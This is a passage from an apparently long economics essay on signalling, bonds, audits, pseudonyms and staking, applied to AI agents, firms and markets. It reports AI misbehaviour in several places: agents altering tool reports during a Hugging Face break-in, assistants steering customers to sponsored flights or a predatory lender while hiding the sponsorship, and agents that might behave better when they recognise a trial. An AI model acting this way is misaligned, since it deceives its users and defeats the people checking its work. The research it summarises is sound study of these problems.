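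*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They accepted no deadlines or common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked teeth.

The objection follows from how tied-hands signals work. Suppose official goodwill is worth 10 to a company, and it would lose 50 if it were proved to have broken a promise. A company that intends to break its word will decline to sign only if the chance of proof is above one in five. Without a deadline, a company that has tested nothing can say it will test later, and the words "where appropriate" let it argue that no test was needed. Careless companies can therefore sign as well as careful ones. Google and Meta did not sign, but this doesn't show that they are less careful, since a company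 that takes promises seriously may be slower to make them.

According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an American executive order of 2 June 2026 called on AI companies to submit their models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Lobbying had reportedly shortened the period from 90 days. Every company loses something from a month's delay, but a careless company also risks a bad test result.

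Anthropic has made more expensive commitments. It held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product, giving up possible revenue, which Imbrie and colleagues use as an example of an instalment cost. Its later dispute with the Pentagon began when it sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, published by The Next Web in October 2026, reported that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation by two votes to one.

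This is also an instalment cost, because the company loses government business for as long as it keeps its limits. Each month that it keeps them is evidence that it values the limits, or the reputation they bring, more than the contracts, but much weaker evidence that its models are safe.

The same limits that may reassure people who fear surveillance gave a military customer a reason to look elsewhere, much as a BMW can help its owner with a bank but put off a potential friend. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

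Other companies now risk losing government contracts if they take the same position. On 5 June, a national security directive ordered agencies to stop buying from AI developers that restrict official use of their products. Chatham House notes that some policy experts see it as a response to the Anthropic dispute. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests treating AI safety as a collective action problem, in which even well-intentioned companies can't afford better practices. The directive makes that problem worse by moving contracts to less restrictive rivals.

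Campaign spending is closest to a pure sunk cost, because candidates don't return the money if a donor later behaves badly. A company that donates to candidates who want looser rules shows how much it wants those rules, but not how careful it is. Donating to candidates who want strict rules is better evidence that it is careful, because it will have to obey those rules, though it may also hope the rules will hold back its rivals.

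In the November 2026 midterm elections, the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favoured stronger safety rules did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). A company that pays to defeat a candidate who wins anyway may later need that person's vote, and can end up with less goodwill than if it had spent nothing.

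## Bonds, audits and entry fees as substitutes for wasted money

An honest sender often has cheaper ways to be believed than paying a sunk cost such as a campaign donation. It can show its evidence, or pledge money that it gets back if it keeps its word.

### When silence is bad news

Suppose five borrowers own businesses worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each can prove the value of their business by showing lenders its accounts, which is free, and none can forge them. If all five stayed silent, lenders would value each business at the average, 60, so the owner of the best one shows its accounts. Lenders then value each of the other four at their average, 50, so the owner of the business worth 80 shows its accounts too. The average for the rest falls to 40, then to 30, as the next owners do the same, until only the owner of the worst business has nothing to gain by showing its accounts. Lenders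 correctly infer from that owner's silence that the business is worth 20.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981. Under this argument, honest senders are believed without spending anything. But Suijs points out that the result depends on disclosure being truthful and costless. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and showing the accounts costs 10, owners of businesses worth less than 20 stay silent, and lenders value each of those businesses at 10.

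Lenders also have to know that the borrower has accounts to show. If half of all borrowers have none, the others can pretend to have none too, and those with businesses worth less than about 41 will do so.

Unravelling also requires senders to know what the receiver counts as good news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes companies that have a reason to say nothing because they don't know what receivers want to hear. An AI company that publishes strict limits on military use may win one customer and lose another, as Anthropic found with the Pentagon.

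### Audits and warranties

Receivers often can't check the evidence themselves, so the sender pays an auditor to do it. Suppose being trusted is worth 10, as in the earlier example where the smallest honest signal cost 3.33, and an auditor passes 95 per cent of good senders and 5 per cent of bad ones. A bad sender expects to gain 0.5 from applying, before the fee, so a fee of 0.6 deters it. A good sender expects to gain 8.9 after paying the fee.

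A careless auditor removes most of this advantage. If it passes 30 per cent of bad senders, the fee has to be at least 3, which leaves a good sender with at most 6.5, compared with 6.67 if it had paid for the wasteful signal. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient when the companies they examine choose and pay them.

A warranty makes the seller pay when its product fails. Suppose a good product fails 2 per cent of the time and a bad one 30 per cent, and the seller promises 40 for each failure. The promise costs a good seller 0.8 per sale and a bad one 12, so if being trusted is worth 10 per sale, only the good seller will make it. The 0.8 goes to customers whose products failed, so it isn't wasted. The promise is worth little if the seller may go bankrupt, and it becomes expensive for good sellers if customers' carelessness causes many of the failures.

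AI developers promise much less than this. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026, *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*). Under such a cap, a customer who pays $1,000 a month and loses a database worth $1 million could recover at most $12,000.

### A worked example of a bond

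A bond is money or assets that a sender pledges in advance and loses if a judge finds that the sender misled someone or defaulted. Suppose a sender posts a bond of 50 for three months, and the money could otherwise have earned 8 per cent a year. Suppose also that judges catch a quarter of cheats and wrongly convict 1 per cent of honest senders.

| Expected cost of a bond of 50 | Honest sender | Cheat |
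|---|---|---|
| Return given up in three months | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Risk of losing the bond | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| Total | 1.5 | 13.5 |

If being trusted is worth 10 to each sender, the cheat would lose 3.5 by posting the bond, while the honest sender would gain 8.5. The honest sender gained only 6.67 by burning money.

The bond satisfies Spence's conditions as other signals do, by costing cheats more than honest senders. Each unit of it costs an honest sender 0.03 and a cheat 0.27, a ratio of one to nine instead of one to three. A bond of about 37 would deter cheats and cost an honest sender 1.1. This difference in cost comes from the judge, so it can exist even where honest and dishonest senders have the same money and abilities.

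Less of a bond's cost is wasted, too. Forfeited bonds can compensate victims, and whoever holds the bond can invest it safely and pass the interest to the sender.

### Where bonds fail

With a bond of 50, cheating becomes profitable if judges catch fewer than 18 per cent of cheats. If wrongful convictions make honest senders lose the bond 5 per cent of the time, the arrangement costs them 3.5, slightly more than burning money would.

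A shortage of capital has a similar effect. A new company that has to borrow at 40 per cent a year pays 5.5 for the same bond. An honest company that can't borrow at all can't post the bond, though a rich cheat can do so easily.

A court can establish whether an adviser stole from a client, but seldom whether the advice was as good as it could have been. Burning money has an advantage as a signal of qualities that no court can verify, because it requires only that good senders gain more than bad ones from being believed.

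Promises about the future are hard to secure because a sender can behave well for three months, collect its bond and then cheat. Accounts and audits have the same weakness, since they describe the past. The bond must also grow with the amount the sender could steal. At these odds, a bond of 50 deters cheating worth up to 13.5, and a sender who could steal 200 would have to pledge about 740.

### When a new name is free

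A cheat with a bad reputation may return under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model how this affects trust. Members of a large online community meet in random pairs, and each member either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Some members leave in each period, newcomers replace them, and everyone can see the past behaviour attached to each name.

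If names are permanent, members can punish anyone who defected in the previous period, and almost everyone cooperates. If members can change names freely, one can defect, collect a payoff of 2 and come back as a newcomer. To deter this, the group imposes dues on newcomers, who must cooperate with established members even though those members sometimes defect against them. If a tenth of the members leave in each period, established members have to defect in about 58 per cent of these meetings to make changing names unprofitable.

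Each time, the newcomer ends up 2 worse off than under cooperation and the established member 1 better off, so the community loses 1. The average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large community whose members occasionally make mistakes. For example, the community could trust newcomers until somebody misbehaves, but that trust would rarely last, because in a large enough group somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

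An entry fee also discourages members from changing names. A slow registration process uses up newcomers' time and benefits nobody, whereas a cash fee only moves money to someone else. But the fee is hard to set when members differ in wealth. If a rich member cares about money a hundredth as much as a poor one does, the fee has to be at least 100 to offset the extra 1 that a rich member gets from defecting. A poor newcomer, who can expect about 10 from an average stay, would not pay that. Friedman and Resnick mention bonds as an alternative, but see an advantage in fees because nobody has to judge who misbehaved.

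One proposal is for an intermediary to give each person one name per community, using encryption so that it never learns which name belongs to whom. Members then distrust anyone without such a name, much as lenders distrust a borrower who won't show its accounts. Members can trust newcomers at once, but only if the intermediary can tell people apart. Where nobody can do that, newcomers still have to pay something before others will trust them, so some visible spending is still useful.

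### Proof of work and proof of stake

Blockchains are shared ledgers kept by many computers, whose owners may be anonymous. One owner could pose as thousands, so influence over the ledger can't depend on the number of names. Bitcoin uses proof of work, in which computers compete to add the next entries by solving a puzzle that takes an enormous number of guesses. This uses up electricity whether the owner is honest or not. Ethereum switched from proof of work to proof of stake in 2022, which cut its electricity use by more than 99 per cent. Owners now pledge some of the blockchain's currency and lose part of it, a penalty called slashing, if they break certain rules, such as by signing two conflicting versions of the ledger.

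Suppose a name costs 1 in electricity each quarter under proof of work and requires a stake of 50 under proof of stake. At 8 per cent a year, locking up the stake also costs 1 a quarter, so a thousand names cost their owner 1,000 a quarter under either system. Under proof of work, the owner spends that 1,000 on electricity, whereas under proof of stake it pledges 50,000, which it can lose if it cheats but otherwise gets back.

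Proof of work costs honest and dishonest owners the same amount. It limits how many names an owner can afford, but doesn't show which owners are honest. Proof of stake can do both if someone can prove the offence. Signing two conflicting messages is easy to prove, because both carry the owner's digital signature. Poor work by an AI agent usually leaves no such evidence. Staking also favours owners who are already rich.

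### Ratings and insurance for AI agents

An owner can copy an AI agent thousands of times and rename every copy at almost no cost, so Friedman and Resnick's problem applies fully to agents. The main attempt to give agents lasting names is ERC-8004, a proposed standard with separate registries for identities, ratings and independent checks of agents' work. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied it on Ethereum and two other blockchains from its launch on 29 January 2026 until 13 May.

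The identity and ratings registries were working, and more than 170,000 agents had registered. Only 3 to 15 per cent of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service to contact. The registry for independent checks had no confirmed launch on any of the main networks.

The ratings carried almost no information. At least 98.7 per cent came with no evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. On Base, one of the three blockchains, submitting a rating cost about a quarter of a cent, and a single top rating was enough to lift the median agent's score above 90 out of 100. Xiong and colleagues also identified reviewers who had received their first money from the same source. When they removed these reviewers' ratings, 87 per cent of the rated agents on Base had no ratings left, although a shared source doesn't prove common control.

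Xiong and colleagues recommend that reviewers put up a stake that they would lose if someone successfully disputed their rating. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that the ratings set no limit on how much a buyer can lose, so software that turns a high score directly into a payment may risk any amount. Under its proposal, inventing new identities would not increase the amount that honest agents are willing to risk.

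Insurers have more reason to check, because they pay if they misjudge an agent. Some have responded by refusing to cover the risk. Lucas reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability and professional policies (*Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, 2026), and Rosanes describes a market with no clear standard (*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, 2026).

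Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, name Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL as companies that already sell specialist cover for risks such as false output and models that perform worse than expected. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, has a policy tied to a certificate called AIUC-1. The company says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk. The number of tests doesn't show how well the certificate separates safe agents from unsafe ones. The share of applicants that fail and the claims that certified agents later cause would be better evidence.

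Other products are still being planned. Cowbell announced a policy in November that American businesses can buy from 1 January 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). It will cover events such as an agent exceeding its authority or making unapproved payments. Harbor, a start-up that has raised 10 million dollars, wants to monitor a company's agents, block harmful actions and back the remaining risk with its own money (Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026).

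Customers can learn something about an agent from its insurance policy only if careless owners have to pay more for it or can't get it. Insurance can also weaken other signals, because a company that can pass its fines to an insurer has less to lose by breaking a promise. Cowbell's cover, for example, may extend to certain fines and penalties where the law allows.

### Stakes for AI agents

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that can cheat its customers and start again under a new identity. A good reputation brings it more business, so it has more to lose by cheating, but it also has more of other people's money to steal. Under some conditions the second effect is stronger, and the temptation to cheat grows with the agent's reputation.

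Suppose an agent handles 1,000 of customers' money, earns a fee of 5 per cent and could steal half. Locking up capital costs it 2 per cent per period. According to the model's formula, a stake of about 459 removes the immediate gain from cheating. The agent would steal 500 and lose the stake, leaving 41, the same as it would earn honestly from a fee of 50 minus 9 for the locked capital. If starting again under a new name cost 100, a stake of 357 would be enough, and the prospect of losing future business would reduce the required stake further.

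These figures assume that a cheat always loses its stake. If it lost the stake only half the time, the first stake would have to rise from 459 to about 938, nearly as much as the customers' money. An honest agent with little capital could then grow only as fast as it could find money to pledge.

The most developed staking scheme for agents' promises is the research prototype that Hua and colleagues call verifiable agent insurance. The company that runs an agent registers a precise promise, such as sending email only to addresses on a list, and deposits money on a blockchain. Software records the agent's actions and regularly publishes a digital fingerprint of the record, so that any later changes to it can be detected. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a claim and posts a small bond. An independent verifier checks the record, and if the user is right, they get paid from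 the company's deposit.

The company has three days to produce the record. If it doesn't, or if the record doesn't match the fingerprint, the user wins, so silence counts against the company. The rule also addresses the danger that agents may tamper with evidence. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which agents had altered what their tools reported in about 7 per cent of the transcripts reviewed.

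Tests of the payment system used 16 claims on Base, and record-keeping cost less than a cent per session. On recorded agent behaviour from three benchmarks, the system's checks flagged 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained a violation and 6.7 per cent of those that didn't. If users reported every violation the system could detect, these rates would be good enough for the bond in the earlier example. A bond of about 15 would deter cheats and cost an honest company 1.3.

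Detection rates varied widely around the average. The system detected more than 90 per cent of successful attacks in which outsiders had tricked an agent, for instance into sending them money. In customer-service tasks it detected only 16 to 19 per cent of violations. Even a bond of 50 fails to deter violations when the detection rate is below 18 per cent. Many agents took a customer's consent in ordinary conversation, which the system can't check. When the researchers made agents record consent in a fixed format, detection in these tasks rose to around 60 per cent.

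Honest companies may also be unable to keep their promises. The two models in the customer-service tests broke at least one rule in 274 of 327 runs. A company that had pledged a deposit on full compliance would have kept losing it without intending to cheat. For now, such a deposit may show a company's control over its agents as much as its honesty.

The prototype covers only rules that a program can check, and relies on a verifier that everyone trusts. A company could also trick its own agent into breaking a promise, then claim the deposit before real victims file their claims. Schemes differ on who should get the forfeited money. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, would divide it equally between a common treasury and an insurance pool. Paying the victim encourages users to report violations, but also to provoke them.

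Copying creates a further difficulty because many copies can depend on one deposit. In an example from Hua and colleagues, a company deposits 1 unit of Ethereum's currency and promises to pay 0.1 for each violation. Ten valid claims use up the deposit. If the same fault appears in a thousand copies at once, the other 990 users have to wait until the company adds more money. It may have no reason to do so if it can start again under a new name.

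## How AI changes the sending and reading of signals

Receivers need deposits and audits most when they can't learn enough from what a sender does or writes, and AI has made writing much less informative. A careful job application used to show that its writer had spent time on it, but a language model can now produce one in seconds. AI agents are also becoming receivers, because people have begun to let them choose products and sellers. How these agents respond to a seller's spending depends heavily on whom they work for.

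### When good writing became cheap

In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off tasks and workers reply with a short proposal and an asking price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the job, and click records to measure how long the worker had spent on the proposal.

Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for 26 dollars less. Asking prices ranged from 30 to 250 dollars, so employers gave the writing considerable weight. This was reasonable because higher-scoring proposals tended to come from workers who had put in more effort, and effort predicted whether a worker would complete the job successfully.

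Once language models were common, employers gave proposals much less weight, and a good proposal no longer predicted success on the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

Spence's conditions explain why AI can make a signal uninformative. In the earlier example, being taken for a high type is worth 10, and each unit of signal costs a low type 3 and a high type 1, so a signal of 3.33 units separates them. Suppose AI cuts both costs to a hundredth. Low types would now be willing to send up to 333 units, but a proposal can't be better than perfectly tailored to the job. If that limit is 5 units, a low type can reach it at a cost of 0.15. Both types then send perfect proposals, so the employer can't use the proposals to tell them apart.

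Galdin and Silbert estimated the signal's value by fitting a model to the market before language models and then simulating that market without proposals. They estimate that employers valued a worker at the 80th percentile of ability 97 dollars more than one at the 20th. Proposals were the best guide to ability, with a correlation of 0.55. The other things employers could see about a worker, including reputation on the site, explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability.

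Without proposals, employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. The most able workers could not make up the loss by competing on price, because they tended to have higher costs.

The combined gains of workers and employers fell by much less, only 1 per cent. Workers no longer spent time on proposals, and wages fell by 5 per cent, which roughly compensated employers for hiring less able people. The information in the proposals was therefore worth only slightly more than the time workers had spent on them, even though it strongly affected who got the jobs. Since selection depends on relative success, a signal can matter a great deal to competing senders while adding very little to the combined gains.

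These figures come from a simulation that deliberately leaves out other effects of AI, such as faster coding. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used 5 million cover letters to study the writing tool that the same website launched in April 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it. The tool made letters much better tailored and raised the chance that an employer would contact the worker by about 3.6 percentage points, from an average of 7 per cent. This estimate is imprecise, and the benefit faded after two months.

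Workers wrote only 17 per cent of the letters with the AI tool, but the correlation between tailoring and being contacted fell by 51 per cent across the market, and the correlation between tailoring and receiving a job offer fell by 79 per cent. An employer who can't tell which letters AI wrote has to discount all of them, so workers who still write their own lose too. The tool may not explain the whole decline, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier.

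Employers relied slightly more on workers' review scores, whose correlation with being contacted rose by 5 per cent. If Galdin and Silbert are right that reputation reveals little about ability, reviews are a poor replacement for proposals. Relying on reviews also puts newcomers, who have none yet, at a disadvantage to established workers.

A website could make applications costly again by charging for them, but this might not restore the information they gave employers about ability. Like burned money, a fee deters weak workers more than able ones only if weak workers have less to gain from applying. Once employers can't recognise ability, a weak applicant is as likely to get the job as an able one. If able workers also have higher costs, they keep less of any given price for the job, so a fee might drive them away first.

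### When AI makes skill easier to see

AI can also make differences in ability more visible. Benzell and Fradkin interviewed the economist Bo Cowgill about *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, his paper with Natalia Berg-Wright and Pablo Hernandez Lagos, in a podcast episode of the same name. In the paper's model, the outcome depends on whether skilled or unskilled people gain more from AI, measured by the covariance between a person's skill without AI and the improvement AI makes to their pitch.

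Suppose a skilled candidate's pitch deserves 8 points, an unskilled candidate's deserves 4, and an employer's judgement of each pitch has a typical error of 2 points. The table shows how often the employer would pick the skilled candidate if the errors are normally distributed.

| | Skilled candidate's pitch | Unskilled candidate's pitch | Employer picks the skilled candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 4 | 92% |
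| AI helps the unskilled more | 9 | 8 | 64% |
| AI helps the skilled more | 11 | 5 | 98% |

Cowgill gives AI art as an example of the last case. A trained artist knows how to describe a picture, so may get much better results from an image generator than a beginner. An employer who wanted to hire an artist would then learn more by letting candidates use AI.

The second case is more likely when the task has a ceiling. A skilled applicant's cover letter may already be too good for AI to improve much. An open-ended analysis of a dataset leaves skilled people more room to do better. Employers may therefore be able to recover some information by setting harder tasks, without making applicants waste anything.

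Cui and colleagues report that AI made employers and investors less accurate at choosing between candidates in an experiment by Cowgill and his co-authors on job applications and start-up pitches. Accuracy fell even though the experimenters told employers whether an applicant had used AI.

Effort may still be visible in how people use the tool. On Freelancer.com, most workers sent AI drafts with little or no change, but those who had previously written better letters tended to spend longer editing. When a worker spent one standard deviation more time on a draft, the chance of a job offer was 0.31 percentage points higher, which is about half the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. Cui and colleagues compared applications by the same person, so differences between workers can't explain this. But a worker may edit more carefully when a job suits them, and such jobs would be easier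 to win anyway.

### AI agents as shoppers

Sahni and Nair found that an advertising label made people call a restaurant more often. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues found the opposite for AI agents in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. They built a mock online shop where agents chose among eight products. They shuffled the products' positions and varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also added labels at random, so better products were no more likely to carry them. One label marked a product as sponsored, and another, "Overall Pick", showed that the shop recommended it.

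For three models released in 2025, the table shows the chance that an agent would choose a product it would otherwise have chosen 10 per cent of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 points higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Besbes and colleagues also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Again, a sponsored label reduced a product's chance of being selected, and a recommendation from the shop increased it.

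Nelson's argument may still apply to AI agents, even though they responded differently from human diners. Sahni and Nair's label helped most when a restaurant had few ratings, but the agents could see a rating and a number of reviews for every product, so an advertiser's confidence added less information. An experiment with unrated products would be a fairer test.

Advertising can still pay when AI agents do the shopping, because the better position it buys on the page can outweigh the harm done by the sponsored label. The estimates imply that the label reduced sales as much as a price rise of 9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, 17 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 13 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the first two models, a seller that moved from the second row to the first could roughly double its price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offset a price rise of only 17 per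 cent, so the label cancelled most of the gain and left little to pay for the advertisement.

A listing's position may matter less as AI agents reason more. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that agents look at more listings than people do and are less affected by a low ranking. Once agents had found the products, position affected their choices mainly when they used little reasoning. If better agents ignore position but are still less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored, a sponsored listing could lose a seller money even if it were free.

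The shop's recommendation resembles an audit because it comes from someone other than the seller. But the agents had no evidence that the shop had checked anything, and the experimenters had assigned the recommendation at random. The agents trusted it much as human receivers trusted the randomly assigned designer shirts. A shop that sold its recommendations could profit from this trust until buyers' agents learned to ignore them. The recommendation had less effect when the experimenters told agents to disregard position and prioritize price.

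Sellers could also influence the agents by rewording product descriptions. In another experiment, a second AI model rewrote one product's description without inventing any features. The product's average market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was shopping. Three quarters of the individual tests showed no clear change, but the largest gain was 23.6 points.

If every seller rewrote its descriptions, these gains might largely cancel out, as they do when everyone buys status goods. Much less would be wasted, however, because a new description costs almost nothing. A new version of a model can also sharply redistribute sales among the same products, so a seller that spends heavily on optimizing for one model risks losing that investment at the next update.

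Older advertising may affect AI agents less directly. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) examined language models' recommendations for skincare, whose quality is hard for consumers to judge, and described an advantage for well-known brands. This may be because the models learn from text that often mentions famous brands. Past advertising could then influence an agent that never sees an advertisement, while a new company would have to wait for people to write about it.

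### When the seller pays the agent's operator

Agents behave very differently when the company that runs them earns money from the seller. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models from seven families as assistants for a flight-booking company. Each assistant had a choice between two flights, one almost twice as expensive as the other. The airline selling the more expensive flight paid the booking company a commission, and the assistant's instructions suggested, but did not require, favouring such airlines.

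Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it 64 per cent of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49 per cent of the time to those who seemed poor.

In the mock shop, the agent worked for the buyer, and the sponsored label was just one more fact about the product. In the flight experiment, the agent worked for and took instructions from a company that the airline was paying. The two results are compatible because the first concerns how agents judge advertising, and the second concerns how far they will follow an employer whose interests conflict with the customer's.

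The airline's commission is closer to a favour than to a signal. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsoring airlines at random, so sponsorship was unrelated to quality. In a real market, a commission would still be weak evidence of quality, because a seller pays it only when it makes a sale. If the worse product is cheaper to make, as in Schmalensee's objection to Nelson, its seller can afford a higher commission on a single sale. Repeat business would reduce this advantage, but a shop that favours whoever pays most may still favour the worse product.

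In a second version of the test, Wu and colleagues varied the commission from 1 to 20 per cent of the price, as well as the customer's wealth. They described each model's choices with the equation

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(C − S)/w + γrS

Here S is the price of the sponsored flight, C the price of the cheaper one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. The constant α is how strongly the model favours the sponsor by default, β is the weight it gives to the customer's money, and γ is the weight it gives to its operator's commission.

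Most models had a high α, and most took some account of the customer's wealth. They responded less consistently to the size of the commission, so a higher commission did not reliably lead to more recommendations. This may be partly because many models already chose the sponsor so often that the rate could hardly rise. Still, the main advantage seems to have come from being a sponsor at all. Under these conditions, sellers have a reason to pay the minimum, and others can learn little about them from the amount they pay.

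In another experiment, a customer asked to book a particular airline, and every model sometimes suggested a sponsored alternative. When models did so, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65 per cent of cases on average. A hidden payment can raise the seller's sales, but it can't work as a signal to a customer who doesn't know about it.

Chatbots can also misuse the idea that advertising proves quality. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that chatbots instructed to persuade praised sponsored books far more than others, while chatbots without such instructions described both in almost the same way. The chatbots instructed to persuade occasionally presented the sponsorship itself as a sign of quality. A chatbot can make this claim for any seller who pays, so buyers have no reason to believe it.

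*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. Many more people chose sponsored e-books when a chatbot tried to persuade them than when the books were placed in ordinary search results. However, when people could swap their book for a dollar, those persuaded by a chatbot were not significantly less likely to keep it. The experiments therefore show that sponsorship changed people's choices, but not that it left them with books they valued less.

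Customers may be able to protect themselves with a short request for a comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test on 12 models, ten of them open-source, and found a similar default preference for sponsors. The request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on the open-source models and to zero on the two OpenAI models. A table puts the prices side by side, which makes it harder to recommend the expensive flight.

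Telling the assistant to act only in the customer's interest worked less reliably. In Wu and colleagues' tests, this instruction led most models to recommend fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsor more than 90 per cent of the time. A seller who pays an agent's operator therefore gets a large advantage over passive customers, but perhaps none over those who ask for the right comparison.

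### Markets where agents trade with one another

When AI agents are both buyers and sellers, selection can act on how they treat each other. For example, an operator of many agents might regularly shut down the poorest and copy the richest. If a good reputation brings an agent more business, this selection should favour honest agents.

Copying the richest agents can reward cheating if it happens before others learn who cheats. Suppose an honest agent earns 10 a round, while a cheat earns 16 a round for three rounds and then 2 a round once others know about it. After three rounds the cheat has 48 and the honest agent 30, so an operator who copied the richest agent then would copy the cheat. After six rounds the honest agent is ahead, with 60 against 54. Honesty would have a smaller advantage if copies of the cheat could start with a clean record. Strong selection may also favour agents that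 were merely lucky, as Alchian warned.

The agents in this example can win trust only through their record. The example therefore doesn't show whether real agents would start to spend visibly, or would trust others more for doing so. A direct test would let one group of agents destroy money in public, let a second pledge money or open its records, and leave a third with only its reputation. It would also have to compare how fast each group grew, because an expensive signal might win more deals and still leave its senders poorer.

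### Finding partners

The Freelancer.com evidence suggests that a signal that takes effort to send can help a good sender win partners. An AI agent can't use this method by writing a careful proposal, because careful writing takes almost as little effort for a bad agent as for a good one. An AI agent's advantage over a human candidate is that a partner can copy it and test it many times.

Suppose a good agent completes 90 per cent of tasks and a bad one 60 per cent. A partner gives each candidate 20 trial tasks and accepts those that complete at least 16. A good agent passes about 96 per cent of the time, and a bad one about 5 per cent. If being accepted is worth 10 and the candidate pays 1 for the trial, a good agent gains about 8.6 on average and a bad one loses about 0.5. Under Spence's conditions, the good agent would keep only 6.67 after sending the smallest honest signal.

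Trials are less likely to reveal rare failures. If an agent does something disastrous once in every 1,000 tasks, a partner needs about 3,000 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The agent might also recognise the trial and behave better than usual, or its owner might later replace it with a cheaper version. Trials let partners check competence fairly easily, but partners still need a stake or a long record to be confident that the agent will keep its promises.

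The shopping experiments suggest another risk for agents that choose partners. An agent that gives a third party's recommendation as much weight as these shoppers did would be easy to mislead with paid endorsements. Its owner would do better to have it choose based on trial results and price, and to find out whether anyone is paying its operator.

### Raising money

Evidence about partners doesn't apply directly to credit. An employer can stop paying a bad worker, but a lender hands over the money before finding out whether the borrower can repay. The hiring, shopping and flight experiments did not involve lending to AI agents, so they can't show whether visible spending would lower an agent's interest rate.

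The experiment by Cowgill and his co-authors comes closer because it included investors who judged start-up pitches. AI made their judgements less accurate, which gives anyone who finances businesses a reason to rely less on polished writing. Macchi's study of loan officers suggests that lenders could use financial records instead. The owner of an AI agent could show a lender every payment the agent had made, if the lender could check that the record was complete.

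Burning money would be a particularly inefficient way to get a loan. Suppose a good borrower has a 2 per cent chance of default and a bad one a 10 per cent chance, and that a lender recovers nothing after a default. To earn 5 per cent on average, the lender must charge the good borrower 7.1 per cent and the bad one 16.7 per cent. On a loan of 100, being taken for a good borrower saves about 9.5 in interest.

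Borrowers make this saving only if they repay, so it is worth about 9.3 on average to the good borrower and 8.6 to the bad one. To deter the bad borrower, the good one would have to burn at least 8.6, or about 92 per cent of its expected gain. The example also leaves out the harm to the lender, which would rather have that money available to repay the loan.

AI can also affect credit from the lender's side. Wu and colleagues tested whether assistants would recommend sponsored services likely to harm the customer, and GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory lender 71 per cent of the time. A lender that overcharges borrowers can afford to pay more for each referral, so its spending on referrals is not evidence that it offers a good deal.

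Macchi's method could show whether AI borrowers benefit from visible spending. Researchers could give human and AI lenders the same repayment record for an AI borrower, vary how much it had visibly spent, and compare the interest rates the lenders offered. Repayment of real loans would then show whether the lenders were right to respond to the spending.
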